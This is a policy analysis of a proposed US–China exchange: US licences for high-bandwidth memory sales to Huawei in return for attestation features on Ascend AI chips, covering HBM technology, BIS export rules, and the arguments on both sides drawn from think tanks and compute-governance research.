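# Trading high-bandwidth memory access for governance features on Chinese AI chips

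## High-bandwidth memory, the US export rule and what China would be asked to build

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of thin, stacked dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Packaging plants mount the stacks right beside a processor, so data can move between the two much faster than across a circuit board. Almost every data-center processor used to train or run large AI models has HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's supply. China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is still expanding its first HBM production.

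Since December 2024, the United States has required a license to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, and its officials refuse applications for Chinese buyers by default. The restriction heavily affects Huawei, which makes Ascend, China's leading line of AI chips. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and identifies HBM as the main limit on its output. The United States could therefore offer to relax the restriction in return for a concession, such as adding functions to Ascend chips that would let outsiders check facts about how the chips' owners use them.

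### Logic dies, memory stacks and the interposer

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the whole packaged device. A packaged AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with HBM stacks, which hold the data they need. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that does no computing itself. Its dense copper wiring provides the thousands of tiny connections needed between memory and logic.

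A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so designers who want more computing power put several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable chip of 2025, has two logic dies of roughly 665 square millimeters each, but Huawei cut the die size to about 400 square millimeters for the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, the share of manufactured units that work. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, and Huawei now depends more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, whose process is less mature than that of the Taiwanese firm TSMC.

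HBM reaches the packaging plant as a finished stack, made by a different company from the one that makes the processor. The memory maker etches deep, narrow holes through the DRAM dies and fills them with metal to connect the layers vertically. It then thins the wafers from the back until the metal shows, and bonds the dies into a stack. A firm that has logic dies but no HBM stacks cannot finish its AI chips. Because the memory is made and sold separately, a government can restrict or permit its sale separately from that of processors.

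### Why large models need memory bandwidth

A language model consists largely of stored numbers called weights. Only a small fraction of them fit on the logic die at once, so the rest stay in memory and move to the die when a calculation uses them. Bandwidth is the rate at which they move, and if it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle.

How much this matters depends on the stage of the work. When a user submits a prompt, the model first processes all of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together, a stage called prefill. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. During prefill, the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. During decode for a single user, it must fetch the weights again for every new token.

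A chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, all of them used for every token, must read 70 gigabytes from memory per token. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), so each read takes 17.5 milliseconds, which limits one user to about 57 tokens per second. The 950PR has the same logic die but a bandwidth of only 1.6 TB/s, which lowers the limit to about 23 tokens per second.

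Prefill makes much fuller use of the chip's logic than decode does. Applying one weight to one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The 950's logic can perform about 10^15 operations per second on one-byte numbers, so at 4 TB/s it has time for 250 operations per byte that arrives. To stay fully busy, it must apply each weight to at least 125 tokens, or a little over 310 with the 950PR's slower memory. A prompt of several thousand tokens easily exceeds both thresholds, but decode for one user applies each weight to only one token per read, which leaves more than 99 percent of the arithmetic capacity unused.

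Operators reduce the problem by serving many users at once, so that each read of the weights contributes to many answers. But the chip must also keep each conversation's intermediate results, called the KV cache, in memory and read them at every step, so memory capacity matters as well as speed.

### Generations of HBM and the memory on Ascend chips

A stack's bandwidth is its number of data connections times the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Successive generations have mostly raised the speed, and HBM4 also doubles the number of connections. The figures below are approximate and per stack. Products vary, and some HBM4 runs faster than the published standard.

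| Generation | Data connections | Speed of each (gigabits per second) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Typical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.6 | 460 | 16 GB |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 820 | 16–24 GB |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,230 | 24–36 GB |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,050 | 36–48 GB |

Huawei's recent chips use several kinds of memory, according to Epoch AI.

| Chip | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Probable type of memory |
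|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Foreign HBM, largely Samsung HBM2E |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Slower memory that is not HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | HBM, from Chinese makers or smuggled |

The 910C's 128 GB corresponds to eight HBM2E stacks of 16 GB each. In its production estimate, Epoch AI assumes a smaller 96 GB variant of the 950DT. For comparison, Nvidia's B300 has a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s.

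The 950PR appears not to use HBM. Huawei describes its memory as a custom design, but in a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI infers that Huawei probably used something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory common in phones, and aimed the chip at prefill because low bandwidth hurts prefill least. Huawei could then save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to decode. This gives Huawei a way around the HBM shortage, but only for some of the work that AI companies need done.

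### The December 2024 rule

The US controls exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, and exporters had to comply with its HBM provisions from December 31. BIS reasoned that China's homegrown AI chips relied on imported HBM, so restricting it would slow China's efforts to produce its own chips.

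BIS added HBM to its list of controlled goods under a new entry, 3A090.c, which covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" (a stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 GB per second per square millimeter. An HBM2E stack that moves 460 GB per second and occupies about 110 square millimeters has a density of about 4.2, roughly twice the threshold. All HBM in production at the time exceeded the threshold. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth because designers could have evaded a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks. The entry also covers memory that departs from the industry's technical standards if its bandwidth density is above the threshold.

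An exporter needs a license to send such memory to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to a sale in a third country if the exporter knows that the memory is going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS presumes approval when the recipient in China belongs to a company from elsewhere, such as a foreign firm's plant, and presumes denial for everyone else.

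Most HBM comes from South Korea, so a control covering only American exports would have little effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaches Korean-made memory through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The version for advanced computing, section 734.9(h) of the export regulations, tests both the product and its destination. A stack from a Korean factory meets the product test if it falls under 3A090.c and the factory relies on specified kinds of American technology or equipment. Memory makers would find that hard to avoid in practice. In explaining a neighboring provision on chipmaking machinery, BIS presumed that every integrated circuit has passed through at least one qualifying American tool. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore need US permission to sell HBM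 to Huawei, and the United States could grant it even though the memory is made in Korea.

BIS treats memory differently once a packager has joined it to a processor. If the main function of the finished package is processing, the package falls under the entries for processors, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which depend on arithmetic performance, and the memory inside is not classified separately. BIS wrote 3A090.c out of concern about loose stacks, which a Chinese company could build into new AI chips, and judged that its controls on finished processors already covered the memory inside them. A stack attached only to a die that acts as its control interface still counts as memory, so a supplier cannot avoid 3A090.c by adding a token piece of logic.

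A narrow exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, lets companies based in the United States or certain allied countries ship stacks with a density below 3.3 without applying for a license. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must send it to the packaging plant without going through a distributor. If the plant does not belong to an American or allied company, it must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks and compares the number with the number shipped. If the discrepancy is above 1 percent, the seller must stop further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy, and if it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days.

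This exception can't be used for Ascend chips. The finished product must stay below the performance thresholds for controlled processors, one of which is a "total processing performance" of 4,800. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the Ascend 950, it is about 1,000 times 8, or 8,000. Huawei has also been on the US trade blacklist, the Entity List, since 2019. However, any deal that supplied memory for declared chips would need a counting procedure similar to the one in this exception.

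BIS also issued a temporary general license, valid until December 31, 2026, to give companies with supply chains in China time to adjust. It mainly helps manufacturers whose products end up outside China, and does not let Chinese AI chipmakers buy HBM for their own processors.

The December 2024 rule restricted China's ability to make HBM as well as to buy it. BIS added controls on machines that etch the vertical connections in HBM, and it redefined advanced DRAM by memory density and cell size so that stacked memory would no longer fall outside its restrictions on factories. Washington could license sales of finished stacks without changing these equipment controls.

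### Changes since December 2024

The main changes since then concern finished processors. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for some chips bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, eligible chips must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, which includes Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. President Trump had announced the policy in December 2025, with a 25 percent fee for the US government.

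An H200 carries 141 GB of HBM3E. A Chinese company can therefore receive advanced HBM inside an American processor under a license, while a request for the same stacks to package with a Huawei logic die still faces a presumption of denial. The episode also shows that BIS can relax its review policy for a class of goods just by publishing a new rule, and can attach technical limits to the change.

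Washington then tightened its chip restrictions just before the November 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came out on November 16 and took effect on November 19, the day the two leaders met. The rule targets data centers outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly equal to 760 Nvidia H100s. The rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, and makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced logic chips manufactured abroad.

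The rule does not change the restriction on HBM sales to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the data center control covers the 3A090 entries except 3A090.c, which covers HBM. The official summary of the rule also lists no change to the license requirement for memory or to the presumption of denial.

The new rule does matter for HBM in one technical respect, because it preserves US jurisdiction over Korean-made HBM. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US never enforced, had extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing to destinations worldwide. The November rule rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps that worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster.

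The November rule could also make memory more valuable to Beijing. Chinese companies have been training models on advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, and a Reuters story in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), predicted that the restrictions would hurt these companies. If they lose that access, they will need more computing power at home, and making more Ascend chips would require more HBM. The size of this effect will depend on enforcement, which had been weak until then.

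Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the summit was warm but left large disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The US-China trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Governance features and the proposed exchange

A governance feature is a function in a chip, or in its firmware, that lets someone verify or limit how the chip is used. The most relevant kind here is attestation, in which a chip uses a secret cryptographic key to sign a statement about its identity, software or activity. An outsider with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that chip and hasn't been altered. For example, an Ascend chip could attest to which firmware version it is running. If that version limited how many chips could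 work together, an inspector would have some evidence that the limit was in place. The signature doesn't prove that the statement is true, so outsiders would also need to trust the hardware and firmware that produced it.

Under the exchange, the United States would license sales of foreign HBM to China in quantities tied to the number of Ascend chips Huawei declares. In return, Huawei would build an agreed governance feature into every chip that uses the licensed memory, and China would let outsiders check those chips' attestations.

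## The case for keeping the memory controls

In August 2025, while Beijing was pressing for looser HBM controls in trade talks, an unnamed official told the Financial Times that "relaxing these controls would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC." Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) repeated the remark. *Trump strikes “wild” deal making US firms pay 15% tax* included a longer version, in which the official also warned that China could start making millions of AI chips a year and that HBM sales to China would take scarce memory from chips sold in the United States.

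*AI and the American Dream* (2026), David Feith's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, called computing power China's "principal chokepoint" in the AI race. Feith, until recently the National Security Council's senior director for technology, was defending export controls in general and said little about memory. The fullest recent case about memory itself is *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that calls for tighter HBM controls. Members of Congress and the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis have made similar arguments.

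These people were arguing against trade concessions or for stricter rules, not against an exchange for governance features. Their reasons also apply to such an exchange, though some apply better than others.

### The part China cannot make in volume

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. They therefore expected memory rather than logic to limit Huawei once its foreign stockpile ran out. They saw confirmation in Chinese negotiators' request for HBM rather than lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

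China's memory makers have not closed the gap since. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in 2026 that China has "virtually no domestic supply" of HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimated in June that only about a quarter of CXMT's HBM3 output works. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese memory maker had HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

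Defenders of the controls disagree about whether memory is the only shortage. The committee also wrote that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips in volume. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, raised the possibility in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that TSMC illicitly made most or even all of the dies in Huawei's 910B and 910C. If he and the committee are right, Huawei would soon run short of logic dies to pair with licensed memory, and relaxing the controls would help it less than the unnamed official feared.

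The usual objection to keeping the controls is that a shortage has bargaining value only while it lasts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who was not proposing to trade memory access for governance features, told Congress that export controls "have bought us some time" and that the question is how to use it, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America. The case for keeping the controls therefore depends heavily on when CXMT will be able to make HBM in volume.

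Feith argues that China will pursue self-sufficiency regardless, and that reducing controls would "subsidize" it. This is a good argument about chipmaking machines, which would help CXMT directly, but a weaker one about finished memory. Wang and colleagues think Chinese chip designers would prefer foreign HBM3 to CXMT's if they could get it, so CXMT would probably lose customers if foreign sales were licensed, unless Beijing ordered them to buy Chinese memory.

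### Memory already sold

One argument for keeping the controls is that Washington could not take back memory already shipped to China, even if it stopped later shipments. People have mostly made this argument about other goods. Patel and colleagues compared selling Nvidia chips to China with renting them to Chinese companies in places such as Malaysia. Both let Chinese companies train advanced models, but Patel and colleagues saw a "critical difference" because the United States can cut off access to rented chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP made a related point about chipmaking tools. It said that once a machine is in China, American officials need Chinese permission to inspect it, may wait weeks or months, and must go under escort, while the factory keeps using the machine.

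Both points apply to HBM. A packaging plant bonds a stack permanently into a processor that may run for years, and no license condition can switch the memory off. Huawei could more easily undo its side of the bargain by changing the firmware or no longer reporting its chips, and it would keep the memory.

The HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 rule took effect shows that past sales can support chip production long afterward. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the rule's announcement and the compliance deadline, enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. Epoch AI still counts stockpiled foreign HBM among the sources of Huawei's production in 2026.

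However, unlike a chipmaking machine, a memory stack goes into one chip and cannot make others. The United States could also release the memory in small batches. If it licensed enough for a million chips a year, delivered every three months, Huawei could break the agreement and keep memory for about 250,000 chips before the next delivery was due. If inspectors took a year to notice the breach, Huawei would have memory for the full million. The size of the loss depends on how quickly outsiders could detect cheating compared with how quickly the memory arrives.

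### Quantity as a substitute for quality

McGuire calculated from the two companies' published plans that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei acknowledges that its chips are weaker and plans to compensate by making more of them. A limit on the number of chips therefore restricts Huawei's only remaining way to compensate. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, compared with about 300,000 without it.

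Patel and colleagues' forecast of chip numbers has not held up well. They wrote that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate is about 1.5 million. Smuggled memory explains some of the difference, as does Huawei's 950PR, which appears to use a slower kind of memory that they had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. HBM still limits Huawei's better chips, so I would not read this as a failure of the control, but it suggests that Huawei can adapt more than they expected.

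The best reply to McGuire draws on his own figures. He estimated that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, which he considered a very aggressive assumption, it would produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. A supporter of the exchange could argue that memory for a few hundred thousand more chips would barely change that ratio, and that Washington might as well get governance features in return.

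McGuire also cares about the absolute amount of computing power China has. In arguing against H200 sales, he warned that more computing power would help DeepSeek and other Chinese developers catch up with American models, and would let Chinese companies build data centers abroad. This disagreement would narrow with estimates of how many extra chips Huawei could finish with licensed memory, given its supply of logic dies, and how much those chips would speed up Chinese developers.

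### Features on chips that need not have existed

This objection applies most directly to trading memory access for governance features, and it follows from the points about volume. If Huawei could not have built a chip without licensed memory, a governance feature on that chip solves a problem the license created.

Suppose Huawei can make 500,000 HBM-equipped chips a year from Chinese and smuggled memory, and a license adds a million more. Outsiders could check the million attested chips but would know no more than before about the other 500,000. Chinese companies could move ordinary work, such as answering chatbot queries, onto the attested chips and save the undeclared ones for whatever the agreement was meant to limit. China would have three times as many new chips, and the 500,000 that already worried Washington would still lack the governance feature.

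Patel and colleagues are also skeptical of governance features in general. They called location tracking, one proposed way to catch smuggled Nvidia chips, "technically intractable and easy to bypass."

The counterargument is that China may eventually build many of those million chips anyway. If CXMT could supply comparable memory two years later, keeping the control would only delay the chips by two years, and Huawei would then build them without the feature. American negotiators could also demand the feature on every new Ascend, whatever memory it used, but they would then need a way to find chips that Huawei didn't declare. The choice depends on how many of the licensed chips China would have built on its own during the years they would be in use, and how many it could hide.

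### Objections in Congress

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, also raised the unnamed official's worry about American buyers in a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary. He wrote that H200s bound for China use HBM3E that American customers could otherwise have had. His letter concerned memory inside Nvidia chips, but selling HBM stacks on their own to China would raise the same concern. Limiting a deal to older generations of HBM might reduce it, depending on whether making them takes up factory capacity that could be used for newer ones.

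His committee also objects to helping China through a temporary weakness. Its 2026 report quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better." The committee assumes that Beijing intends to make its own advanced chips, and asks whether American exports should meet China's needs until it can. In an earlier letter from December 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP credited the controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment with holding back SMIC and CXMT. Supporters of the exchange have to show that the feature would be worth more than the time China would save, which again depends on how long the shortage would otherwise last.

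Another objection is that bargaining over export controls encourages Beijing to ask for more. RANE (2025), a risk-analysis firm, predicted that Trump's willingness to ease the controls would have this effect, and gave Beijing's insistence on HBM as an example. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* distinguishes "foundational" controls, which are meant to contain China's chip industry, from "transactional" ones, which Washington imposes or lifts as bargaining tools. Restrictions on chip-design software were transactional, since the United States introduced them during the 2025 trade dispute and then withdrew them.

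The HBM control was originally considered foundational, and trading it would signal to Beijing that other foundational controls may also be negotiable. A supporter of the exchange could answer that a security concession from China is different in kind from rare earths or a summit. Beijing's next request should show whether it sees that difference, particularly if it asks for the equipment to make HBM.

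Support in Congress for restrictions has grown this autumn. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that the Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim pressed Trump in September over his dealings with Xi. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing consensus for limiting chip exports to China. EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026) reported that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, wants tighter controls before the end of the year. Those statements were mainly about processors, but few of the same people seem likely to welcome HBM sales to Huawei.

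### SemiAnalysis's advice: withhold memory, sell weaker chips

Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025, "By no means should HBM be allowed to be shipped into China." They also wanted the government to put CXMT on the Entity List immediately. CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and they thought well-designed sanctions could greatly slow that conversion. Because CXMT can outsource some steps to packaging companies, they recommended restricting those companies too. They also asked intelligence agencies to look for smuggling, after suppliers had used nonworking chips to get Samsung HBM into China.

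Their advice on Nvidia was more permissive. They accepted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China with reduced arithmetic speed but plenty of memory. They argued that Washington should allow a stronger chip only when Chinese companies could ship significant volumes of a competitor to the H20E, a version of the H20 with even more memory.

Banning loose HBM while selling chips that contain it has a commercial rationale as well as a military one. An H20 buyer gets computing power but remains dependent on Nvidia, whereas Huawei can use a loose stack to finish a competing product. The AI Frontiers commentary argues similarly that if H200 sales are meant to draw Chinese customers away from Huawei, the policy works better while Huawei is short of memory.

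Washington has not followed this advice closely. It opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, although McGuire puts that chip's processing power at over six times the H20's. CXMT was still not on the Entity List in July, when a bipartisan letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP requested a formal review to add it.

SemiAnalysis seems at least as convinced of the HBM shortage as before. Wang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the shortage could be worse than CXMT's slow progress alone would imply, because foreign suppliers have little to spare and so have less reason to risk breaking the rules. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 4, 2026) calls chip smuggling undeniable and says that "the status quo is not coming back." Nothing in it suggests a change of mind about HBM, but it is unclear whether SemiAnalysis would still leave Nvidia's weaker chips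 on sale.

Supporters of the exchange have a fairly strong objection to this combination of policies, which already sends HBM to China without getting verification in return. The United States approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee count reported in a November 2026 Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Rhodium Group also doubts the commercial reasoning, since Beijing wants to escape dependence on American technology and will keep backing Huawei whatever Nvidia sells. If Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips order just as many of Huawei's Ascend chips, the Nvidia sales do little to justify withholding memory from Huawei.

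## The case for trading memory access for governance features

A search of policy writing and research papers found no one who has proposed licensing HBM to China in return for governance features on Chinese chips. Anyone arguing for this trade has to draw on premises from people writing about other deals, at least one of whom has rejected a similar trade with China.

### Earlier offers of chips for commitments

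*Chips for Peace* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain loosely inspired by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls on chips, among other tools, to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced AI hardware and software. O'Keefe envisions the United States and its democratic allies at the center and mainly poorer countries as recipients, and leaves open whether China could join.

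One of O'Keefe's conditions is that sharing should not let a country break the agreement and keep what it has received. HBM only partly meets this condition, because China would keep every stack already delivered.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga, proposes the mechanism closest to this one. A Biden-era rule would have let a company in a partially restricted country import the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a license. Burga wanted to cut that to 200 in countries suspected of passing chips on, and to allow the rest only if the chips had certified security features, such as a way to check their location. The think tank CNAS (2024) similarly suggested exempting hardware with an approved set of features from new export restrictions. Both proposals would reward American companies for modifying American chips.

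Burga explicitly ruled out using such features to justify exports to China, because a determined state might defeat them. The plan only tightened the rules for ordinary chips, so if the features failed, restrictions would be no looser than before. The HBM exchange would loosen a near-total ban, so if the feature failed, China would have the memory without Washington getting anything in return. A supporter of the exchange has to accept more risk than Burga did, and the main reason to accept it is that Huawei's chips are already in China and carry no feature that Washington can check.

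### Chinese chips that American features cannot reach

Most American work on governance features concerns chips that American companies design. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). This verification would reveal nothing about Huawei's Ascend chips, however well it worked. If Chinese companies replace Nvidia chips with Huawei's, monitoring built into American chips will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power.

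This gap matters most for agreements to limit dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break such an agreement must be under some form of control. That means preventing misuse of monitored chips, monitoring new chips and finding existing unmonitored chips. They compared eight proposals and found that they focused mostly on chips already being monitored.

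The exchange would help with new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking them is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts, including HBM. The draft treaty notes in *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, similarly describe the supply chain as easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. Because SMIC fabricates Huawei's logic dies, memory is one of the few components through which foreign governments can still influence how an Ascend is built.

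The exchange would, however, fall short of Koopmanschap and Barten's own principle, because it would leave undeclared Ascends unchecked. Some of China's existing chips are also hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and could attribute another 1.1 million only to China as a whole. Satellites reliably reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

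A supporter could reply that the exchange makes more sense as a source of evidence about particular models and data centers than as a way to enforce a limit on Chinese AI development. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study a proposed secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and make checkable statements about the chip's work, or enforce rules on it. They suggest that if only a few chips had the processor, a developer could use them to run agreed tests on a finished model and prove that the results were genuine. With more of these chips, a developer could also prove how it trained a published model. Both proofs require the processor only on the chips that did the work. But to show that nobody in China had secretly trained a forbidden model, inspectors would need to account for nearly all of the country's AI chips.

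Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, raise the possibility that the United States may not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if it keeps its lead through strong chip controls and protects its models from theft. Controls that concentrate AI chips in a few countries also make verification easier, since fewer governments have to take part. Selling memory to Huawei would work against keeping the US lead. It would do less damage to verification, because a country that already makes AI chips on China's scale would have to be part of any serious agreement anyway.

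### An offer that loses value

O'Keefe warned that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside it. The same reasoning favors an early deal on memory, because once CXMT can supply Huawei with enough comparable stacks, Washington will have little left to offer.

That could take longer than some people expected. In February 2026, AI Frontiers estimated that China would make enough HBM that year for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to the H100, but called the estimate highly uncertain. Downing reported in November that China still wasn't producing HBM in volume, which suggests the estimate was too high. CXMT is still struggling with HBM3, so an offer of foreign HBM2E or HBM3 will probably become less attractive to Beijing well before an offer of HBM4 does.

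The falling value of memory access is a reason to trade it only if the United States gets something lasting in return. Once Huawei no longer needed foreign memory, it could leave the governance feature out of new chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave even a hardware-enforced agreement by producing chips without the required hardware. The United States might therefore relieve the memory shortage in its last years and get verification that lasts only until the shortage would have ended anyway.

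But both governments might by then want the verification for its own sake. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to show when that could happen. Suppose a government values the present balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If breaking the agreement first gives it a 75 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, before allowing for catastrophe. An 11 percent risk of catastrophe reduces that to about 1, and at any higher risk the government does better staying in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie get a similar threshold, around 10 percent.

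The model assumes that the agreement removes the major risks and that each government recognizes the danger. If Beijing thought the risk was 2 percent, it would not have this reason to stay in the agreement. A memory deal might still give the two sides useful practice. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a limit on nuclear tests.

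Chatham House's more fundamental objection is that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because smugglers get around the controls and developers such as DeepSeek keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. This supports trading memory access while it is still valuable, but it also lowers the value of the governance features Washington would get in return, since they matter less if the chips do. Aarne and Petrie answer that more efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the most capable models will still need large clusters. This is persuasive for frontier models but less so for a fixed level of dangerous capability, which smaller and harder-to-find clusters will reach as methods improve.

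### Supply that Washington can stop

Verification cannot physically prevent a violation or force anyone to keep verifying. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the monitored country must have something to lose, such as further chip sales. Memory suits this purpose because every new chip needs new stacks. At eight stacks per chip, a million chips a year would use about 670,000 stacks a month. The United States could halt deliveries without asking China to return anything and without starting a wider trade fight. A quick response also makes cheating less tempting because the cheater has less time to build a lead.

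But the threat would weaken as the deal went on. After three years at a million chips a year, China would have three million, and a halt in memory sales would affect only the fourth million. By then, CXMT might be able to supply the memory for those. Washington might also be unwilling to carry out the threat. As Rhodium Group recounts, the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, but by mid-July it had promised to license the chip again, after lobbying by Nvidia and pressure from China's controls on rare earths. Samsung and SK Hynix would have similar reasons to lobby for continued memory sales.

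Washington could keep more of its leverage by licensing a small amount of memory at first and increasing it each year. If it licensed enough for 100,000 chips in the first year, 300,000 in the second and a million in the third, the coming year's deliveries would always be worth more than everything China had already received. But most of the memory would then arrive in the third year, when CXMT may need less help to replace it. Washington has reason to allow sales quickly while the shortage lasts, but also to go slowly because China might cheat. The case for the exchange therefore depends on CXMT remaining behind for several years.

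### How the exchange differs from a sliding scale

Some American officials want to relax chip controls for commercial reasons, without asking for any feature on Chinese chips in return. Rhodium Group calls this a "sliding scale," in which American companies may sell China better chips as Huawei's own chips improve. It contrasts this with the Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" approach, which tightened limits on what China could buy to keep the American lead as wide as possible. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales on commercial grounds in July 2025: "We want to keep having the Chinese use the American technology stack" (quoted in Outlook Business' *Paying the Chip Toll*).

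The H200 decision followed the same logic. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* relayed a report that officials had concluded Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascend chips. A government that overestimates Chinese output will relax its controls too early. The commercial return is also uncertain. According to FDD (2025), a think tank critical of the sales, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidy programs.

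A sliding scale for memory might allow exports of HBM2E now and HBM3 once CXMT could make it in volume. UnHerd came close to this position in August 2025, when it argued in response to Beijing's request for HBM that people often overstate the effect of export controls and understate their cost to the West. But exporting memory would partly undercut the commercial case for selling it, because foreign stacks would help Huawei compete with Nvidia.

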